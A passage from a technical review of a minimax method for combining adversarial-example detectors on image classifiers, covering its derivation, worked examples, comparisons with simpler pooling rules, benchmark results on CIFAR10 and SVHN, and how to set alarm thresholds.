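The fourth step shifts weight towards the detectors that m currently fits worst. The paper's two formulas for this update simplify to the version in Macchiavello and Sacchi (2019), *Efficient accessible bounds to the classical capacity of quantum channels*. The paper's sums run from 0 to K, although there are only K detectors. If the logarithms are base 2, the update needs 2 in place of e.

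Two rounds on the four scores give:

| Score | Starting weight | Divergence from 0.350 | Weight after round 1 | Divergence from 0.459 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.250 | 0.820 | 0.394 | 0.572 | 0.464 |
| 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.053 | 0.122 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.168 | 0.205 | 0.305 | 0.185 |
| 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.424 | 0.229 |

The combined score starts at the plain mean, 0.350, and moves to 0.459 and then 0.507. It rises to about 0.52 before settling at 0.500, with half the weight on the 0.95 detector and half on the 0.05 detector. Convergence is slow near the end because the weight on the 0.10 detector falls by only about 12% a round, so a program that stops early will give a slightly different score.

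*Geometry of Arimoto Algorithm* (2019) proves a useful condition for checking such a program. At the optimum, every detector with nonzero weight has a divergence from the combined score equal to the capacity, and every detector with zero weight has a divergence of at most the capacity. Here 0.95 and 0.05 both have a divergence of 0.495 from 0.5.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) maximised the same quantity with a general-purpose optimiser from SciPy in an earlier version of the work, *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*. The two methods should give the same result apart from rounding, since only one combined score is optimal.

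### An exact formula for yes-or-no verdicts

With only two possible verdicts, the defender doesn't need an iterative algorithm. The formula below is derived from the equations above, not taken from Granese and colleagues' paper.

Let a be the lowest score and b the highest. For a fixed q, the divergence D(s‖q) is a convex function of s, so its maximum over the range from a to b is at a or b. A detector with a score in between can never be the worst case, and the defender can ignore it. This is why two of the four weights shrank to zero in the example.

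In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) prove a more general version of this result. They study classifiers that are equally accurate overall but give conflicting answers for individual people, such as loan applicants, and they use the same capacity to measure the conflict. With c classes, at most c of the classifiers are needed to determine the capacity, however many there are. A detector's verdict has two classes, clean and tampered, so two detectors are enough.

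At the best q, the two extremes must have equal divergences. If D(a‖q) were larger, moving q towards a would reduce the worst case, and the same holds for b. Setting D(a‖q) equal to D(b‖q) and collecting the logarithms gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = (H(a) − H(b))/(b − a)

Solving for q gives the logistic function of the right-hand side:

q* = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t = (H(a) − H(b))/(b − a)

If all the scores are equal, the combined score is that value. A program should also return the midpoint when a and b are almost equal, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) contains a lemma about channels with two inputs and two outputs that leads to the same formula.

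| Scores | H(a) | H(b) | t | Combined score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.325 | −0.353 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.999 | 0.325 | 0.008 | 0.353 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

With a threshold of 0.5, one detector's score outweighs the other three in the last two rows. In the second row, three detectors give scores of at least 0.80, but the combined score is below 0.5 because the fourth score is nearly 0. In the third row, one score of 0.999 is enough to flag an image that the other detectors score as probably clean.

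The combined score stays near the midpoint between the lowest score, a, and the highest, b, always lying between 1/e and 1 − 1/e of the way from a to b (roughly 37% to 63%). It leans towards whichever of the two is closer to 0 or 1, which is why the second row gives 0.41 while the midpoint is 0.45. If the penalty were the squared difference between q and the true probability, the minimax answer would be exactly the midpoint. Averaging the lowest and highest scores, which requires no information theory, therefore gives a similar result.

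Because the minimax rule uses only the extreme scores, adding copies of a detector does not change the result. This is useful when several detectors rely on the same evidence, as the four logit networks do. A plain mean would count three near-copies of a poor detector three times.

However, larger pools are more vulnerable to a single detector's mistake, because adding a detector can widen the gap between a and b but never narrow it. Suppose each detector scores clean images at 0.05, except for 5% that it mistakenly scores at 0.99. One mistake raises the combined score from 0.05 to 0.54. If the mistakes are independent, at least one detector makes one on 19% of clean images in a pool of four, and on 64% in a pool of twenty.

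The rule also depends heavily on each supplier's calibration. A detector that outputs 0.999 when the evidence justifies only 0.8 will often have the highest score in the pool, and the highest and lowest scores together determine the result.

Hsu and Calmon's measure of conflict could help a defender interpret the combined score. It is e raised to the power of the capacity in nats. For two classes it runs from 1, when all the scores are the same, to 2, when one detector gives 0 and another gives 1. Four scores of 0.5 and the four scores in the first row both give a combined score of 0.5, but the measure is 1 for the identical scores and 1.64 for those in the first row. The defender might send the image with conflicting scores to a person for review. Hsu and Calmon warn that the measure can look small even when the scores differ considerably.

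The two-score formula doesn't work when there are more than two outcomes. *MOSAIC* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2024) applies the same minimax mixture to detecting text written by language models. Each model in the pool assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Because a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, any number of the models could have nonzero weight, so *MOSAIC* uses the iterative Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute new weights at every position in the text.

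The method uses the mixture of models to measure how surprising each token is, then compares this with the surprise expected if one of the models, the reference model, had written the text. It classifies the text as human if the measured surprise exceeds the expected surprise by at least a set amount.

Dubois and colleagues also show that picking detectors without data to test them is risky for a defender. Binoculars, an earlier method, compares a fixed pair of language models. On GPT-4 text, its AUROC ranged from 29% to 97% depending on which pair of Falcon models it used. A mixture avoids having to choose the best pair, which requires labelled text. However, the method of Dubois and colleagues still uses a sample of human writing to select the reference model.

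### The original objective also has a simple answer

The objective that Granese and colleagues call intractable is easy to solve when there are only two verdicts. For a fixed q, the cross-entropy is a straight-line function of s:

C(s, q) = −ln(1 − q) + s ln((1 − q)/q)

The line's largest value is again at a or b. The line slopes upwards if q is below 0.5, so b is the worst case, and downwards if q is above 0.5, so a is the worst case. If q is 0.5, the line is flat and every detector gives ln 2.

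The best choice of q is the point between the lowest score, a, and the highest score, b, that is nearest to 0.5. If all the scores are above 0.5, that point is a, and if all are below 0.5, it is b. If a is below 0.5 and b is above it, the best choice is 0.5, because moving q in either direction raises the cross-entropy for one of the extremes above ln 2.

This agrees with a general theorem. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that, for a set of probability distributions that contains all its own mixtures and limits, the report with the smallest worst-case log loss is the member with the highest entropy. The mixtures of the detectors' scores fill the range from a to b, and the point in that range nearest to 0.5 has the highest entropy.

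The exact solution is less useful than the one from the bound. It gives 0.50 for all three rows of the table and for every other image whose scores fall on both sides of 0.5. The detectors disagree on these images, and the defender would have no way to rank them, because any threshold would flag either all of them or none.

The original objective also gives uninformative detectors too much influence. If one detector returns 0.99 and another returns 0.5, its exact solution is 0.5, so the uninformative detector cancels the informative one. Minimising the divergence instead gives 0.79.

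The difference comes from the entropy term. An uncertain score can be the worst case even if q matches it perfectly, because its cross-entropy is still high. Hsu and Calmon reject cross-entropy as a measure of conflict for a similar reason: it isn't zero even when all the classifiers agree. Divergence subtracts the part of the penalty that no choice of q could avoid. Granese and colleagues adopted it because it was easier to compute, but it is therefore also a better objective than the one they started with.

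### What "optimal" means

Granese and colleagues call their combined detector optimal, which is correct for the problem they solve but not necessarily for others.

The combined score minimises the largest divergence, which appears in the upper bound, but it generally doesn't minimise the original objective, the worst-case cross-entropy. For detector scores of 0.5 and 0.99, the combined score is 0.79 and has a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the exact solution.

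The minimax rule is also optimal only relative to the detectors' own scores. If one detector's score is the true probability, the defender's expected log loss exceeds that detector's by at most the capacity, which is at most ln 2. If none of the scores is close to the true probability, this guarantee has no practical value. For example, if four detectors all give a tampered image a score of 0.02, the combined score is also 0.02 and the worst-case divergence is zero.

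This is why the theory needs an effective detector for every attack method, meaning one that accurately tells clean inputs from those altered by that method. Suppose that every detector scores clean images at 0.05 or less, and that at least one scores each tampered image at 0.95 or more. The combined score is then at most 0.05 for clean images and at least 0.45 for tampered ones, however low the other detectors' scores are. A threshold between those two values separates the images completely, but a threshold of 0.5 could miss some tampered ones. Choosing the threshold without data is a separate problem, as is handling an attack for which the pool has no effective detector.

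The assumption also requires the defender to trust the suppliers. Granese and colleagues warn in their 2023 version that someone could poison the detectors by tampering with their training or parameters. Under the two-score formula, tampering with one detector is enough to limit the combined score. If one detector always returns 0, the combined score can never exceed 0.5, and if one always returns 1, it can never fall below 0.5. An attacker who knows the detectors could also try to make one return a low score without tampering with it.

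Grünwald and Dawid caution that minimax methods in general have their own problems, and they decline to recommend them over the alternatives. A rule that prepares for the worst case performs somewhat worse in ordinary cases, and whether that is sensible depends on how likely the worst case is.

### The mean, the maximum and majority vote

The mean is the best choice if each detector is equally likely to be the right one, because it minimises the average divergence under equal weights, by the identity in the third step of the derivation. For the scores 0.95, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the mean has an average divergence of 0.31 and a worst case of 0.82. The minimax score has an average of 0.36 and a worst case of 0.49.

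If each attack method corresponds to one detector, as the derivation assumes, the equal odds in the threat model seem to favour the mean. The minimax rule makes more sense if the defender doesn't believe those odds, which Granese and colleagues say they adopted for simplicity. A real attacker may well always use the same method, perhaps the one that most detectors in the pool handle badly.

The mean also becomes less sensitive to any single detector as the pool grows. If one detector gives an attack a score of 0.95 and the others return 0, the mean is 0.24 with four detectors and 0.095 with ten. The minimax score is 0.45 in both cases. This is probably the best argument for the minimax rule when each detector in the pool catches only one kind of attack.

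Taking the maximum preserves a lone specialist's score. In the ideal case above, it separates clean from tampered images even more widely than the minimax rule does, with scores of at most 0.05 for clean images and at least 0.95 for tampered ones. But one false alarm can produce the same maximum as agreement among all the detectors. A clean image with scores of 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 has the same maximum as a tampered one with 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The minimax rule also uses the lowest score, so it gives these images 0.50 and 0.88.

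A majority vote turns each detector's score into a yes or a no and counts the votes. Unlike the minimax rule, it resists a single broken or poisoned detector. But it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, and it fails whenever most of the pool misses an attack, which could be the normal situation for a pool of specialists.

| Rule | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | One detector may be the only one that catches the attack | One very low or very high score can outweigh all the others |
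| Mean | The detectors are about equally reliable and rely on different evidence | Dilutes a lone specialist, counts near-copies several times |
| Maximum | False alarms are very rare | Any one detector can raise an alarm |
| Majority vote | Most detectors catch most attacks | Ignores a lone specialist, discards confidence |

### Estimating reliability without labels

All these rules can process the first image that arrives. A defender who can wait for a batch of unlabelled inputs could instead use the pattern of agreement among the detectors to estimate how reliable each one is.

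The best-known approach is the Dawid-Skene method (1979). It starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote, and estimates each detector's true and false positive rates as if these labels were correct. It then uses those rates to compute new label probabilities, giving reliable detectors more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Spectral methods use the covariances between detectors instead. The covariance of two detectors is the share of inputs that both flag, minus the product of the shares that each flags. Let p be the share of tampered inputs and g a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If two detectors make their errors independently once one knows whether the input is clean or tampered, their covariance is

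cov₁₂ = p(1 − p) g₁ g₂

With three detectors, the defender can combine the covariances so that the other detectors cancel out:

cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = p(1 − p) g₁²

Suppose 20% of inputs are tampered and the three detectors have gaps of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The covariances are 0.0768 for detectors 1 and 2, 0.0384 for 1 and 3, and 0.0288 for 2 and 3. Applying the formula to each detector and taking square roots gives 0.32, 0.24 and 0.12, which are in the same proportion as the true gaps. The defender therefore learns which detector is best, and by how much, without any labels. With more detectors, spectral methods extract the same information from the whole table of covariances.

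A square root can be positive or negative, so the data are equally consistent with every detector being wrong more often than right. This is the swapping argument in another form. To choose the sign, the defender has to assume that most of the detectors are better than chance.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 are copies of one weak network, which catches 40% of tampered inputs and flags 10% of clean ones, while detector 3 has a gap of 0.8. The copies always flag the same inputs, so their covariance is 0.134 instead of the 0.014 that independent errors would produce. The formula then rates each copy as 3.5 times as good as detector 3, although each copy's true gap is less than half of detector 3's. Four logit networks with the same ten inputs could easily cause a milder version of this error.

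A multi-armed attack violates the assumption even if the detectors are built differently. Detectors that catch PGD well tend to flag the same inputs when the attacker uses PGD and miss the same inputs when the attacker uses another method. Their reliability also changes with the attacker's choice, so estimates from one batch may be wrong for the next.

Rare tampering makes the estimates noisy. Suppose the attacker alters one input in a hundred, and two detectors catch 90% and 70% of those while each flags 10% of clean inputs. Even if the detectors' errors are independent, the defender would need roughly 50,000 inputs for the typical error in the estimated covariance between their outputs to fall to 10% of the true value. A service with heavy traffic could collect that many in a day, but a hospital scanner might take years.

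## What the minimax combination achieved in tests

Granese and colleagues (2024) tested the minimax rule with MEAD, a 2022 procedure for measuring how well detectors work against an attacker who uses several methods.

### How existing detectors did

In the original study, Granese and colleagues (2022) ran five detectors on MNIST and CIFAR10. Three of these, NSS, LID and KD-BU, learn from both clean and attacked images. NSS uses image statistics, while LID and KD-BU use values from inside the classifier. The other two, feature squeezing and MagNet, need only clean images. MagNet learns to reconstruct clean images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of tampering.

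NSS, LID and KD-BU were trained only on PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.03125. All five detectors were then tested on 24 groups of attacks on CIFAR10 under the strict rule, which counts an image as missed if the detector misses any version of it. The table gives the average AUROC for the L∞ groups, first with one attack objective at a time and then with all four together.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback-Leibler | Gini | Fisher-Rao | All four |
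|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 76.9% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| LID | 75.7% | 79.9% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 53.8% |
| KD-BU | 64.8% | 68.1% | 53.7% | 67.8% | 36.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 73.0% | 77.5% | 58.2% | 75.7% | 52.7% |
| MagNet | 79.2% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 80.0% | 78.0% |

The single-objective columns each include at least three attack algorithms (FGSM, BIM and PGD), so the last column raises the number of attacked versions per image from three or four to 12 or 13. LID scored 17.5 points lower there than under its worst single objective, while NSS and MagNet dropped by less than two. Combining the objectives lowers a detector's score only slightly if it misses the same images under each one.

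Part of the fall comes from the scoring rule. On average, eight to ten of the versions fool the classifier, so random scores would give an AUROC of only about 10%. KD-BU's 36.8% is therefore well above chance, though still of little use. Granese and colleagues compare it with the usual 50% when they call KD-BU worse than a random detector in most settings.

Testing a detector against only one attack objective can be very misleading. Against PGD attacks with an L2 limit of 2, feature squeezing flagged 3.6% of clean images when set to catch 95% of cross-entropy attacks, but 68% when set to catch 95% of Gini attacks. Gini attacks move an image to where the classifier is least sure of its answer, and Granese and colleagues suggest that detectors trained only on clean images easily mistake such images for clean ones.

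Averaged over the norms, NSS had the best AUROC on CIFAR10, 71.8%, but it had to flag 66% of clean images to catch 95% of tampered ones. Results were much better on MNIST, where MagNet had the best AUROC, 93.4%, and flagged 30% of clean images.

### When the pool had a detector for every attack

The 2024 tests used the four logit networks as the pool and NSS as the baseline. In the first tests, the attacker used only PGD under the L∞ norm, with the same four objectives the networks had trained on, so the theory's main assumption held.

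The table gives the CIFAR10 results as AUROC / FPR at 95% TPR.

| L∞ limit | NSS alone | Four networks combined | Four networks and NSS combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 87.3% / 46.7% | 95.6% / 18.8% | 95.3% / 16.5% |
| 0.0625 | 97.8% / 8.9% | 97.3% / 8.0% | 97.1% / 6.3% |
| 0.125 | 99.6% / 0.6% | 96.8% / 7.8% | 97.1% / 3.2% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% / 0.6% | 96.5% / 8.1% | 96.8% / 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% / 0.6% | 96.5% / 8.1% | 96.9% / 3.4% |

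The combination was clearly better than NSS at the smallest limit and clearly worse from 0.125 upwards. A likely reason is that larger changes disturb the image statistics more, which helps NSS, while the logits look much the same once the attack has succeeded. Familiarity with the attacks doesn't explain the difference, since each method did worse at the limit used in its training, 0.03125 for NSS and 0.125 for the four networks.

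Nearly all the combination's errors involved Gini attacks. When Granese and colleagues left out the Gini attacks and the network trained on them, the other three networks had an AUROC of at least 99.9% at every limit and an FPR of 0.0%. Those three networks also detect each other's attacks, so they overlap more than they specialize. Gini attacks are probably harder to detect because the classifier's output can also be uncertain for clean images, and a detector given only the logits can't tell the two cases apart.

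The table also shows a drawback of a rule that depends on the highest and lowest scores. At a limit of 0.125, NSS alone flagged 0.6% of clean images, but combining it with four weaker detectors raised this to 3.2%. A defender who knew in advance that this attack was coming would do better to use NSS alone.

### When the attacks went beyond the training data

The full MEAD test is closer to what a defender would face, because the attacker used other algorithms, norms and limits, and the pool often had no detector suited to them. The NSS figures for CIFAR10 are the same in both papers, so one can also compare the combination with the other detectors from 2022. The last column gives the one of those four with the highest AUROC. Each entry is again AUROC / FPR at 95% TPR.

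| Attacks on CIFAR10 | NSS | Combination | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 limit 10 | 54.0% / 90.3% | 56.8% / 90.4% | Feature squeezing, 76.6% / 65.9% |
| PGD, L1 limit 40 | 76.1% / 67.3% | 92.1% / 26.4% | Feature squeezing, 74.6% / 64.9% |
| CW, L2 | 56.4% / 90.8% | 53.4% / 92.3% | Feature squeezing, 86.7% / 46.3% |
| DeepFool | 57.0% / 91.7% | 82.3% / 53.7% | LID, 70.9% / 86.9% |
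| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L∞ limit 0.03125 | 83.0% / 55.3% | 82.3% / 59.8% | Feature squeezing, 59.6% / 79.0% |
| The same with Square Attack, L∞ limit 0.125 | 9.4% / 99.9% | 88.9% / 40.8% | MagNet, 87.0% / 40.0% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L∞ limit 0.5 | 82.5% / 100.0% | 94.6% / 9.7% | MagNet, 98.0% / 3.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 88.5% / 38.8% | 82.7% / 52.4% | LID, 88.0% / 58.1% |

The combination had a higher AUROC than NSS in 19 of the 24 groups and averaged 79.6% across all of them, compared with 66.7% for NSS. When set to catch 95% of tampered images, it flagged 55% of clean ones on average, while NSS flagged 75%. The combination's false positive rate was below 10% in only two groups and above 24% in all the others. This is an improvement on NSS, but few people would accept a detector that rejects more than half of their clean images.

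The largest gain that Granese and colleagues report, 79.5 points, comes from the group with 13 simultaneous attacks. It reflects NSS's poor performance more than the combination's strength, since MagNet came within two points of the combination on the same attacks and flagged slightly fewer clean images. The combination had a higher AUROC than all five older detectors in 12 of the 24 groups.

However, a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the best detector for it. Of the five detectors, feature squeezing had the highest average, 69.0%, about ten points below the combination. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper's favour, although the comparison relies on figures from the earlier paper.

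The combination did worst against attacks that make small changes. The CW attack fooled the classifier on 95% of images, yet the combination's AUROC was 53.4%, barely above the 50% that guessing would give here, since CW was the only attack in its group. NSS scored three points higher on CW, although Granese and colleagues write that the combination beats NSS on every L2 attack. Feature squeezing reached 86.7%, which supports the earlier suggestion of pairing the combination with detectors that look for other signs of tampering.

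Larger attacks weren't always easier to detect. For PGD under the L1 norm, the combination's AUROC fell from 62.1% at a limit of 5 to 56.8% at 10, then rose to 92.1% at 40. On average, only 1.3 of the four versions fooled the classifier at a limit of 5, compared with 2.2 at 10. The detector therefore had more versions to catch at 10, but the changes weren't yet large enough to detect easily.

Testing one attack at a time shows where the errors in the larger groups come from. Against Square Attack alone, the combination flagged 39.6% of clean images, compared with 40.8% against all 13 attacks, so Square Attack accounts for almost all the difficulty in that group. At an L∞ limit of 0.03125, by contrast, the AUROC was 82.3% for the whole group but at least 89% for each of the 12 attacks separately. The detector must have missed different images under different attacks, and the strict rule adds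 those misses together.

Granese and colleagues also ran a version of AutoAttack made up of two improved forms of PGD, a minimal-distortion attack and Square Attack. Under the L∞ norm, the minimax combination had an AUROC of 76% to 79% and an FPR of 58% to 61%. For L1 and L2 attacks, its AUROC ranged from 57% to 76%.

### What an AUROC far below 50% means

NSS's 9.4% on the group of 13 attacks is close to what random scores would give under the strict rule.

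In tests with single attacks, NSS had an AUROC of 9.4% on Square Attack and at least 99.3% on each of the other 12 attacks. Guessing would give 50%. NSS had learned to recognise PGD, which led it to usually rate images altered by Square Attack as cleaner than untouched photographs. The Mahalanobis detector made the same kind of ranking error with PGD.

Reversing the scores would fix this for Square Attack but lower the AUROC on the other attacks to below 1%, so the defender would need to know which attack was in use.

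A simple inequality turns an AUROC into a limit on how many attacks a detector can catch. Choose any threshold, then draw one tampered and one clean image at random. If the tampered image scores above the threshold and the clean one doesn't, the tampered image has the higher score. This happens with probability TPR × (1 − FPR), so

AUROC ≥ TPR × (1 − FPR)

When its threshold is set to flag 0.6% of clean images, NSS catches 95% of PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.125. Its AUROC on Square Attack is 9.4%, so at the same threshold it can catch at most 0.094/0.994, or about 9.5%, of those images. A defender who had tested NSS only on PGD would expect to catch almost all attacks, but an attacker using Square Attack would get at least nine in ten images through.

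A fairly high AUROC can also hide a serious weakness. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, NSS had an AUROC of 82.5% but an FPR of 100% at 95% TPR. Two types of FGSM attack seem to be responsible. NSS had an AUROC of about 85% on each, as one would expect if it ranked roughly 15% of the tampered images below practically every clean one and the rest above. To catch 95% of them, the defender would have to lower the threshold until it flagged everything. The combination's largest improvement in FPR, 90.3 points, was at this limit.

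### Which detectors the pool needed

Granese and colleagues tried every possible pool made from the four networks and NSS. They found that good results required the network trained on Gini attacks. That network did poorly on its own, but pairing it with just one other detector worked surprisingly well.

This fits the other results. Only the Gini network uses the classifier's uncertainty as a sign of tampering, so a pool without it can't use that sign. The other three networks are so similar that adding a second or third of them helps little.

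In an earlier version of the work, Granese and colleagues (2023) added NSS as a fifth detector for attacks on which another detector had beaten the four networks. Adding it improved the AUROC or the FPR in every case, and the larger pool usually also beat NSS alone. They report similar results for adding feature squeezing. But these tests covered only attacks on which the four networks were known to be weak, so they don't show whether the extra detector worsened detection of other attacks.

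The combination took about 5 seconds to run for each attack, compared with 20 for NSS. Training took an hour and three quarters for each network, but in the theory the third party does the training.

### A bound for attacks that no detector has seen

Granese and colleagues also give a bound on how much worse a detector can do when the attacker adopts a new method. The "old error" is the share of all inputs, clean and tampered, that the detector misjudges when the attacker uses known methods. The "new error" is the same share for the new method. The bound is:

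new error ≤ old error + d + label disagreement

Here d is twice the total variation distance between the tampered inputs the known methods produce and those the new method produces, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Label disagreement is the probability that the correct verdict on an input differs between the two situations. This could happen if the new attack produces an image that previously counted as clean.

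The proof adapts a result by Ben-David and colleagues on classifiers that meet a new kind of data. It changes one thing at a time:

1. Keep the old inputs but judge the detector by the new correct verdicts. The error can rise by at most the label disagreement.
2. Replace the old inputs with the new ones. The detector misjudges a certain set of inputs, and the probability of that set can rise by at most d.

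If the old error is 5%, the distance is 0.1 and the labels agree, the new error is at most 25%. Once the distance reaches 0.475, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits the error.

Real attacks can be this far apart. At the same threshold, NSS flags at least 95% of PGD images and at most 9.5% of Square Attack images, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.855. This makes d at least 1.71, so the bound allows an error of more than 171%.

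The bound could be tightened by removing the factor of two. A new attack doesn't alter the clean inputs, so the false positive rate stays the same and only the miss rate can change. By the definition of total variation distance, the miss rate can rise by at most that distance. Even with this change, the upper bound on NSS's miss rate for Square Attack images would be at least 85%.

The detector can still work when the distance is large, because the distance counts every difference between the attacks, including those that the detector ignores. Suppose a new attack works exactly like PGD but also sets one corner pixel to a value that PGD never gives it. The two distributions then have no images in common and the distance is 1, yet a detector that barely reacts to that pixel would do as well as it does against PGD.

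A defender without data can't calculate any of the bound's terms. The error on the old attack requires labelled inputs, and the distance requires samples from both attacks, one of which may not exist yet. Even a researcher with many samples would struggle to estimate the distance between distributions of images with 3,072 values each. The bound mainly formalizes the unsurprising idea that detectors should do well on attacks that closely resemble those they already catch.

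### Problems with the SVHN figures

The second dataset was SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers. When the pool had a detector for every attack, the combination appeared to beat NSS at every limit. At an L∞ limit of 0.125, for example, its AUROC was 94.8%, compared with 91.3% for NSS.

But Granese and colleagues also report that NSS had an FPR of 0.0% at 95% TPR, and the two NSS figures can't both be right. By the inequality above, a detector that catches 95% of tampered images without flagging clean ones has an AUROC of at least 95%, allowing for rounding.

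The other NSS results on SVHN suggest a cause. In the full MEAD test, NSS had an FPR of exactly 91.3% in 18 of the 24 groups, and none of its AUROCs exceeded that number. This would happen if the software measured the area under the curve only up to an FPR of 91.3% instead of 100%. For the attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.125, adding the missing area would raise the AUROC of NSS to between 99.6% and 100%. NSS would then beat the combination at every limit. NSS already has the lower reported FPRs in these tests, flagging at most 2.1% of clean images, while the combination flagged between 6% and 26%.

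The correction would rarely change which detector did better in the full test. The missing strip can add at most 8.7 points, while NSS was 56 points behind on the group with 13 attacks. The combination flagged 29% of clean images for that group.

The error may also have led to a poor choice of baseline. Granese and colleagues trained NSS with six limits on attack size. Judging by the highest AUROCs and the recurring FPRs, the curves stop at an FPR of 91.3% for the version trained with a limit of 0.0625, 35.5% for 0.25 and 3.1% for 0.5. They used the 0.0625 version, which has the longest curve and therefore allows the highest AUROC.

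In tests with FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks at L∞ limits of 0.25 and 0.5, the 0.25 version of NSS flagged only 0.1% of clean images. The chosen version flagged 88.9% and 86.7% at the two limits, and the combination flagged 16.4% and 14.4%. If these false positive rates are correct, the 0.25 version would have easily beaten the combination on both groups of attacks.

The results for pools that include NSS are also erratic on SVHN. At an L∞ limit of 0.0625, adding NSS to the Kullback-Leibler and Gini networks raised the AUROC from 94.4% to 99.6%, but adding NSS to all four networks lowered the AUROC from 94.6% to 87.4%. The CIFAR10 results seem much more reliable, because the NSS figures there don't show this pattern.

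### What the tests leave open

The limit on the attacks used to train the four networks also made a large difference. On CIFAR10, the combination's average AUROC over the 24 groups ranged from 67.6% with a limit of 0.5 to 80.6% with a limit of 0.0625. Granese and colleagues used 0.125, which gave 79.6%, so they don't appear to have picked the limit that made their method look best. Comparing limits this way takes labelled images, which the defender doesn't have. The defender therefore has to accept the supplier's choice, and a bad one could reduce the combination to about the level of NSS alone.

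No single training limit worked well against every attack. Networks trained with a limit of 0.03125 had a combined AUROC of 91.0% on DeepFool but only 58.3% on FGSM, BIM and PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.5. Networks trained with a limit of 0.5 had 56.2% on DeepFool and 91.3% on the other three attacks. The four networks in each pool were all trained with the same limit, so the tests don't show how well the minimax rule would do with a mixture of limits.

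The 2024 paper doesn't compare the minimax rule with the mean, the maximum or a majority vote. The combination usually did better than each of its four networks, so pooling them helped, but a plain average might have helped just as much. The conditions also suited an average fairly well, because one team trained all four networks in the same way, which probably made their scores more comparable than scores from unrelated suppliers would be.

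The 2024 tests used only 32-by-32-pixel images, and both target classifiers were ResNet-18 networks. Granese and colleagues leave larger datasets to future work. They also report no error bars or repeated training runs, so a difference of a point or two between the combination and another detector is weak evidence that either is better.

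## Setting the alarm threshold without clean samples

The minimax rule gives every input a score, but the defender must still decide which scores should raise an alarm. Granese and colleagues flag an input when its combined score exceeds a threshold γ from 0 to 1, but they don't say how to choose γ. They don't need to choose it for their tests, because neither AUROC nor the FPR at 95% TPR depends on a threshold set in advance.

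A detector can rank inputs well and still fail to raise an alarm. Halving every score preserves their order, and therefore the AUROC, but a threshold of 0.5 then never raises an alarm because no score exceeds it. Kaul and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that a threshold halfway between their limits for clean and tampered inputs rarely produces errors, but calculating those limits requires clean data.

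### Why 0.5 is not a neutral choice

A threshold of 0.5 seems to flag the inputs that are more likely tampered than clean. But that is true only if tampering is as common as it was in the supplier's training images. Suppose half of those were tampered, and let p be the share of inputs that the attacker really alters. For a score s, the true odds of tampering are

s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p)

If p is 1%, an input that scores 0.5 has a 1% chance of being tampered, the same as before the detector ran. The chance reaches 50% only at a score of 0.99.

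The minimax combination rarely produces a score as high as 0.99. Its score lies at most 63% of the way from the lowest detector score to the highest, so it can reach 0.99 only if every detector gives at least 0.97. The defender also has no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.5 to any other.

### Most alarms are false when tampering is rare

If an attacker alters 100 of 10,000 inputs, a detector with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 40.8%, the combination's figure against 13 simultaneous attacks, it also flags about 4,040 of the 9,900 clean inputs, so only about 2% of the alarms are real.

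| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.8% | 95 | 4,039 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Catching all 100 tampered inputs would raise the share in the first row to only 2.4%. The false positive rate matters most, and the defender can't measure it.

The table's lower rows are optimistic, because a higher threshold also catches fewer attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the classifier's layers. On CIFAR10, the detector caught 95.4% of FGSM attacks when it flagged 10% of clean images, but 57.7% when it flagged 1%. In the example above, the 1% setting would give 58 real alarms and 99 false ones.

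Small errors in the false positive rate also matter when a detector screens many inputs. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day for phishing. If the false positive rate is 1.5% instead of the intended 1%, the team has to review about 250 more legitimate emails every day.

### With no data: limit the number of alarms

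A defender who knows nothing about the scores can still base the threshold on how many alarms people have time to check. If they can check 50 a day and 10,000 inputs arrive, the defender flags the 50 inputs with the highest scores. If inputs can't wait until the end of the day, the threshold can be the score that 50 of the previous 10,000 inputs exceeded, although the number of alarms will then vary.

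Fixing the number of alarms at 50 limits the workload and the number of false alarms, but it doesn't control the share of alarms that are false or the share of attacks the defender misses. If nobody is tampering, all 50 alarms are false. If the attacker alters 1,000 inputs, the defender misses at least 950 of them.

An attacker could also exploit the limit of 50 reviewed inputs by crudely altering 50 inputs, so that they get the highest scores and use up the reviewers' time. More carefully altered inputs would then go through. Choosing some of the 50 inputs for review at random would partly address this.

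### With unlabelled traffic: use a quantile

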